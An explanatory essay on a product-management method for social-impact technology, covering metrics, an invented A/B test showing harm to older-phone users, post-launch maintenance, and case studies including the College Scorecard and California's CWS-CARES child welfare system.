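The product manager decides which numbers count as success. Greenberg and colleagues warn against vanity metrics such as the number of users, users per day and clicks. Ordinary advice is less strict. Product School, a training company, also warns against vanity metrics such as downloads, but recommends daily active users instead. Daily use of a food-assistance form could be a bad sign, since people may be coming back because they could not finish it. More useful measures would be the share of eligible applicants who receive the right benefit and how long they wait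 for it. These are harder to collect because they depend on what happens after the applicant leaves the site.

A good metric can also mislead if the team looks only at the average. According to Mind the Product, Pham suggested in her 2019 keynote asking, for any A/B test, whether it puts one group at a disadvantage. The following invented test shows why.

The food-assistance team randomly assigns 10,000 applicants to its current form, version A, and another 10,000 to a redesigned form, version B, then counts how many finish each. Ninety percent of applicants use computers or newer phones, and the other 10 percent use older phones, on which version B loads slowly.

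| Applicants | On each version | Finish version A | Finish version B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and newer phones | 9,000 | 5,400 (60%) | 5,940 (66%) | +540 |
| Older phones | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 400 (40%) | −100 |
| All | 10,000 | 5,900 (59%) | 6,340 (63.4%) | +440 |

The overall rate rises by 4.4 percentage points, so a team that looks only at the bottom row will release version B. It will miss that people with older phones, who were already 10 points less likely to finish than everyone else, are now 26 points less likely.

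To catch this, the team has to choose the groups before the test begins. If it looks at 20 groups afterwards, chance alone will probably produce a worrying result in one of them. The team also needs enough people in the smallest group. With only 1,000 applicants on each version, the same percentages would make the overall gain just statistically significant, but not the harm to older-phone users. There would be only 100 of them on each version, and a gap of 10 points between groups that small would appear about 15% of the time even if the two versions worked equally well. To have an 80% chance of detecting the harm, the team would need almost 400 older-phone users on each version, which means nearly 4,000 applicants on each.

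A website can record the type of phone automatically. Disability, race and income are harder to record, because the team must ask for the information and then protect it. Aspen Institute's *Responsible Data Practices for Product Equity* gives teams a starting point for collecting demographic data ethically. McKinsey's *Responsible product management* found that for product managers who had not yet acted on inclusion, the biggest challenges were getting relevant, specific user metrics and devising reliable tools. Any breakdown of the results will leave out people who never opened the form and people who are affected by the product but don't use it, such as the flatmate.

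Once the team has found the harm, it can release version B to everyone and accept the loss, keep version A and give up the gain, or delay the release to make version B load faster on older phones and test again. It can also give version B to most people and keep version A for older phones, which would raise the overall rate to 64.4%, higher than either version alone. That looks like the best immediate answer, but the team would then have to maintain two forms and would likely neglect the one for older phones.

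### After the launch, and who is on the team

"Shipping is fun," Greenberg and colleagues write, and maintenance "is not as glamorous". They want a team to be ready for the system to fail, or to work as designed but not meet people's needs. The product manager has to decide who will answer for the product after launch, what would make the team withdraw a change, and how users can report a problem. 18F's advice on going live includes plans for reverting a change. A failure to meet people's needs is harder to detect because it triggers no alarm. Pham told Product Thinking that product managers must listen to users even when they do not want to hear what users have to say.

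In government, maintenance problems often start with the contract, before anyone writes code. Ad Hoc, a contractor that builds government services, says agencies often hire one team to develop a service and another to run it, which it calls a recipe for instability. The developers leave at launch and take most of the knowledge with them. An agency has made this mistake if nobody can name the person who would fix the food-assistance form next year.

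The Playbook's last step is staffing, though a team that follows the method should start with it. Teams should include people with different professional skills, people from different agencies, both contractors and government employees, and members of affected communities. Civic technologists call involving community members "building with not for". Code for America's *Designing For, With, or By* goes further, arguing that solutions are most effective when communities gain the skills and resources to create their own in future. A product manager rarely controls hiring but can often decide whom to invite and when. The usual mistake is to invite people too late. For example, someone who once relied on food assistance and joins after the agency has settled on an online form can improve its wording, but cannot easily point out that the letters are going to the wrong address.

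### What is new, and where the method gives no rule

Most of the method is standard product practice. *Inspired* (Saloi, 2021) summarises Marty Cagan's well-known book of the same name. Cagan argues that good teams solve problems instead of adding features, and that they check four risks before deciding to build: whether customers will buy the product, whether they can use it, whether engineers can build it, and whether it works for the business, including legally. Discovery, short cycles and mixed teams all fit this approach. But a product could pass all four checks and still harm someone who never uses it, and the Playbook's social questions address that risk.

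Others have asked similar questions. Microsoft's *Define the purpose* has teams list who will use a technology, who else it will affect and how it could harm people. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* offers a toolkit that includes harms modelling and a "community jury". In a thesis on how teams identify undesirable effects, Rigotti found that practitioners were interested in "consequence scanning", a way to anticipate problems, but that it differed from what they currently did. Pham's main contribution is to put such questions into steps that a product team already takes, where people are more likely to ask them than in a separate ethics review.

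The method is much better for finding harms than for deciding what to do about them. In the invented test, version B helps 540 people finish and stops 100. A team that counts only completed forms would release it, but a team that refuses to make any group worse off would reject it, along with many useful changes that slightly inconvenience somebody. A team could compromise by giving losses extra weight. Version B would then be worth releasing only if one lost application counts for less than 5.4 gained ones. The right weight depends on facts, such as whether people with older phones can easily apply at an office, and on a judgement about fairness. Greenberg and colleagues ask teams to consider users and society but give no weights or order of priority. Consulting experts, as Pham advised in 2019, adds knowledge, but someone still has to choose the weights.

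The method also has no threshold for deciding not to build, though Greenberg and colleagues accept that some technologies perhaps should not exist. A discovery sprint could show that the state does not need the food-assistance form, but a team with a budget for a form has a strong incentive to find a use for one. Roy treats removing existing systems as a normal option. She told Mind the Product about a request to build a 15th system for the Children's Health Insurance Program, which became a project to remove ten.

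Pham has had to make such judgements herself. Tech Brew's *How Workday evaluates whether AI is up to a task* (2024) reports that part of her job at Workday was to assess the risk and effectiveness of using AI for a given function. The company also had a "responsible AI council" of executives, according to TechRadar's *Things are getting a little bit scary*. Workday made particular people responsible for the question, which is reasonable when no general rule will fit every product. A state agency could do the same by naming the person who can cancel the form before the discovery sprint starts.

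## Cases from government and industry

Practitioners visit Pham's class to talk about their work, and students research cases themselves, as Joshi and Schunemann did for the US Department of Education. The Playbook by Greenberg and colleagues has a section of examples, and any reader can contribute to it by email. Pham discusses other cases in her public talks. Nearly all of these accounts come from people who worked on the product or who recommend the method, so they need checking against outside evidence.

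Besides the guests from the US Digital Service (USDS), venture capital and civic technology, Product and Society lists Kasia Chmielinski, Jeff Maher and Lisa Gelobter as guests. Chmielinski worked at USDS on technology for the opioid crisis and co-founded a collective on ethical AI. Maher has advised state digital teams in Massachusetts and California. Gelobter helped launch the streaming service Hulu before she joined the government, and now runs a company that deals with bias and harassment at work. There is no public record of which projects they discussed in class.

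### The College Scorecard

The College Scorecard is a federal website for comparing colleges by cost, graduation rate, debt and later earnings. It is connected to the course through a guest speaker, Gelobter, who worked on it as the Department of Education's Chief Digital Service Officer. Joshi and Schunemann's case study covered product management at the same department, but Product and Society does not name the product, so it may not have been the Scorecard.

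The project began as a political fight. According to Government Executive's *How a Digital Swat Team Drove Home Obama's College Scorecard*, the Obama administration had spent nearly three years on a plan that universities and members of Congress feared would rate colleges and tie financial aid to graduates' earnings. The White House eventually gave up on ranking colleges and settled for publishing data about them. "We were brought on knowing what the goal was," said Gelobter, who started in April 2015. Policymakers, rather than the product team, decided whether the government would rank colleges, which was the question that mattered most to the colleges.

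The U.S. Digital Service says in *Helping Students Make More Informed College Choices at Department of Education* that families struggled to find reliable, comparable data on whether a college's students were likely to graduate, find middle-class jobs and repay their loans. Many also had no adviser to help them.

The project drew on hundreds of interviews with students, parents and guidance counsellors. Government Executive reports about 9,000 people, but that figure covers the broader Scorecard effort over several years and includes college officials. In her launch announcement, Gelobter described high school students in Anacostia, a neighbourhood of Washington, and a counsellor who made sure every one of them got into a college. The team also met 38 members of the youth organisation 4-H, who complained of inaccurate data on agricultural programmes, and a mother in Maryland looking for the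 cheapest way to train as a medical technician.

The first prototype was a cardboard iPhone with slips of paper for screens. Gelobter thought it probably cost less than a cup of coffee. The team showed it to students before writing any code, and watched which words appealed to them and which scared them. The team designed for phones first to reach young people. It worked in two-week cycles and reordered its priorities at weekly critique sessions.

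The team also published the underlying data, nearly 2,000 data points on each of more than 7,000 colleges, going back 18 years. It released the data through an API, which lets other people's software request data automatically, and ran its own website on the same API. Gelobter hoped others would build tools for low-income students and for students who were the first in their family to go to college. Eleven organisations were using the data by launch day. The most important new figures, which came from tax records, were the share of students earning over $25,000 six years after they enrolled and median earnings ten years after they enrolled.

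The site went live in September 2015, less than three months after the team started coding. It had more than 850,000 users in two weeks, compared with 160,000 for the previous version in the whole year before. Hillsdale College and Grove City College objected that the site left them out because they don't accept federal aid. Patricia McGuire, the president of Trinity College, saw "limited utility for consumers but large potential for misrepresentation of social realities". Colleges are a good example of what the Playbook means by affected non-users, because a college could lose applicants because of a poor figure even if nobody who worked there opened the site.

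### Whether students chose differently

USDS's progress report on its goals for the Scorecard illustrates vanity metrics. One goal was to engage a diverse set of students, "especially high-need, low-income and first-generation college-goers". As evidence, USDS cited the 850,000 users from the first two weeks. For another goal, "more informed college matching", it cited 1.5 million users by September 2016. Neither number shows who the users were or what they did next. Together they suggest that interest faded quickly, since more than half of the first year's users came in those two weeks.

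Before May 2016, the only evidence of the Scorecard's effect on students was anecdotes and the department's count of users, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Early Evidence* (2016). That month, two researchers at the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, released a study based on dated records of every SAT score that students sent to a college. Sending a score is a fairly good sign that a student means to apply, so the researchers could estimate how interest in each college changed after the Scorecard came out.

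In the published version of *Student Responsiveness to Earnings Data in the College Scorecard*, Hurwitz and Smith (2018) estimated that a college received 2.4% more scores for each 10% increase in its reported earnings. A college that normally received 1,000 scores could have expected about 24 more if its reported earnings had been $44,000 instead of $40,000. Figures on cost and graduation rates had no effect on the number of scores. Almost all of the response to the earnings data came from well-resourced students and high schools.

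The difference between students' responses to earnings and to the other figures makes it hard to credit the design process. Cost and graduation rates were already public, and the redesign was supposed to make them clearer. If clarity had been the main obstacle, students should have responded to those figures too. They responded only to the earnings data, which were new and existed because the Treasury and the tax authority had shared their records. Good design may still have helped students notice them. Brookings' *Is College Choice Impacted by Data in the College Scorecard* mentions the easy-to-read format as a possible influence, along with the earnings data's own appeal and the media attention.

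The result for different groups is more discouraging, because USDS had wanted above all to reach students without advisers or money. A site that helps only well-resourced students could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The interviews in Anacostia may have made the site easy for students there to use, without giving them a reason to visit it or someone to discuss it with. SAT scores leave out some people, including many community college applicants, so the Maryland mother's choice would probably not appear in the data.

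More detailed information might have worked better. The 4-H members and the Maryland mother were all looking for a particular kind of training, but the Scorecard at first gave earnings only for whole colleges. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, tested a website with earnings for each field of study at 25 high schools in Virginia. Fain (2017) reported in *Little Interest in Earnings Data Among Prospective Students* that few students used it and that it had "no detectable impact". An experiment in Chile had more encouraging results. According to *The Effects of Earnings Disclosure on College Enrollment Decisions*, information about earnings led poorer students to enrol in degrees whose past students had earned more after costs. The effects were small, but their value was far greater than the cost of providing the information.

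These results suggest the product was cheap and well made but had a modest effect, mostly on students who needed it least. It has been more clearly useful as a source of data. Google put its figures into search results, and researchers still rely on it. Bloem, Hu and Hurwitz (2025) used it in *Understanding Variation in Post-College Earnings* to examine what people miss when they compare colleges only by median earnings. 18F also reports in *Turning data into informed choices* that the department's own digital team later used the same methods in other projects, though 18F was describing its own work.

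### California's child welfare system

California's child welfare system is one of the examples in the Playbook, a guide by Greenberg and colleagues. The Shorenstein Center's introduction to the guide says the state took "an agile approach" (building in short cycles) and thereby ensured "faster delivery of services". So far, the state's own documents do not support this claim.

The new system, CWS-CARES, will replace a database that dates from 1997 and has about 30,000 users, according to the Office of Technology and Solutions Integration, the state office that requests the project's funding. The project started with small releases. Techwire's *Child Welfare Services' 'Snapshot' Up and Running* reported that the first went to 22 county social workers who were helping the state research and design the system. Techwire's *CWDS Releases New Tools as Part of System Upgrade* described a second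 release, which let staff search for a person across the old database from a single field. This put working software in front of real users early, as the Playbook recommends. But the old database stayed in service, and when Greenberg and colleagues last updated the Playbook, in May 2024, CWS-CARES was still more than two years from launch.

The state office asked for $256 million for 2025–26 alone, and the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature on the budget, put the project's total cost at around $2 billion through 2026–27.

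The state planned to launch CWS-CARES everywhere in October 2026, after a pilot that involved a full switch to the new system. Child Welfare Digital Services (CWDS), the state project building CWS-CARES, announced changes to that plan in *Strategic Adjustment for CWS-CARES Readiness* (2025), after a federal shutdown, funding problems and feedback from federal officials. A simulation replaced the pilot, with county staff practising on copies of real cases. It was due to open on 8 June 2026, but CWDS postponed the opening in *CWS-CARES Production Simulation Launch Timeframe* so that counties would have a stable system to practise on.

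In July, CWDS dismissed rumours of a delay until June 2027 and confirmed the launch date of 26 October in its *CWS-CARES Weekly Digest* (2026). County staff were already finding serious faults. Marin County's supervisors asked for a delay of six to eight months in their *August 17 Letter to State Budget Committees* (2026), because testers had seen active cases marked as closed and records were not transferring reliably from the old database. They warned that gaps in the data could leave reports of abuse uninvestigated or lead to a child's death. On 3 September the project's board postponed the launch by six weeks, to 7 December, according to CWDS's *Important Update* (2026).

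CWS-CARES will still be unfinished at launch. CWDS's *CWS-CARES Public Library* lists the complete first version for 1 May 2027, and the training materials for launch include guides to approved workarounds. Counties will begin retiring the other systems that CWS-CARES replaces only after that. Sacramento County's *The CARES Connection* lists a second version for April 2028.

This doesn't prove that short cycles made the project slow. A single long contract might have gone even worse, and some of the obstacles came from outside the team. The California State Auditor has found that the state's approval process for technology projects in general is lengthy and can delay them. State law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the project to use feedback from users only to the extent that it can do so without significantly increasing cost, schedule or scope. This weakens a product manager's case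 for making an expensive change that a social worker requests.

California built the system in short cycles, but after the state dropped the pilot, all 58 counties were due to switch to it on the same day. There may be a good reason for this, since a child's record has to follow the child between counties, which is harder with two databases. But it meant that most problems had to be found in the simulation. Many were. More than 16,000 people had logged in by late August, and CWDS says weekly releases have fixed hundreds of defects and data problems since July. "Faster delivery" could fairly describe those repairs or the early search tool, but not the replacement of the system.

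### National websites in Mexico, Peru and Argentina

The Playbook's examples also include the single government websites that Mexico, Peru and Argentina built to let people find public services in one place. In June 2018, Pham had some contact with the people behind them at a Kennedy School meeting of government digital teams, including teams from all three countries, and contributed to a framework for judging how mature such a team is. The Belfer Center's account of the meeting, *2018 State of Digital Transformation* (2018), covers Mexico most extensively.

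Mexico's team set an aggressive timetable for gob.mx, the national website for all agencies, and published a calendar that outsiders could hold it to. Internet use and smartphone ownership doubled while the team was rolling out the site. Nobody had designed the site for emergencies, but it was well known and proved valuable after an earthquake in 2017, when the team put volunteer-built tools for mapping the damage and finding relatives at the top of the site.

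The Belfer Center also warns that a team taking such a public approach may lose the trust of the public and its political sponsors if its project is delayed or fails. Britain's digital team started with smaller, quieter projects. The account of gob.mx does not include figures on how many people completed a service there, or how long it took them compared with visiting an office. Those figures would show whether combining the websites saved people any trouble.

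### Airbnb and Slack

In her 2019 keynote, Pham argued that companies should build dedicated teams for social good. According to Mind the Product, she cited the permanent product team that Airbnb, the home rental company, created to fight bias and promote diversity in response to racism on its platform in 2016. She thought it unfortunate that companies needed such teams to fix their blind spots, but called them a step in the right direction. Airbnb is not among the Playbook examples that the Shorenstein Center lists.

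The example suits her argument about product decisions. Hosts turn guests away, but Airbnb decides what hosts see about a guest before accepting and whether they have to approve each booking at all, and a product team can change both. A permanent team also makes sense because this kind of discrimination appears after launch, in how people use the product, and a discovery sprint could easily miss it. The risk, as with ethics teams, is that everyone else leaves the problem to that team.

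Mind the Product's account of the keynote includes no results, so it doesn't show whether the team succeeded. The best measure would be how often booking attempts succeed for guests whom hosts perceive as belonging to different races, before and after each change. The number of people working on the problem, or of features they have released, would be another vanity metric.

Slack, the workplace messaging service, is the Playbook's main industry example. In its introduction to the guide by Greenberg and colleagues, the Shorenstein Center says that the company "considered wide human experiences and trust". This describes an intention, and it is not evidence for the method without a particular decision and its effect on users.

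### Cases as evidence for the method

Advocates of this way of working chose the cases, and people tend to choose projects they are proud of. A fair sample would include teams that failed despite careful discovery and teams that did well without it. The California case is informative partly because the Shorenstein Center presented it as a success and the state has since had to publish its difficulties.

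Even the College Scorecard, the case with the best evidence, has no comparison group for the method. Hurwitz and Smith could estimate the effect of the earnings data because earnings differed between colleges. Nobody built a second Scorecard without the interviews and the cardboard phone, so the effect of those steps is unknown. An agency with 20 forms to replace could learn more by randomly choosing ten to begin with a discovery sprint, giving every team the same budget, and comparing how many eligible people in each group get what they applied for.
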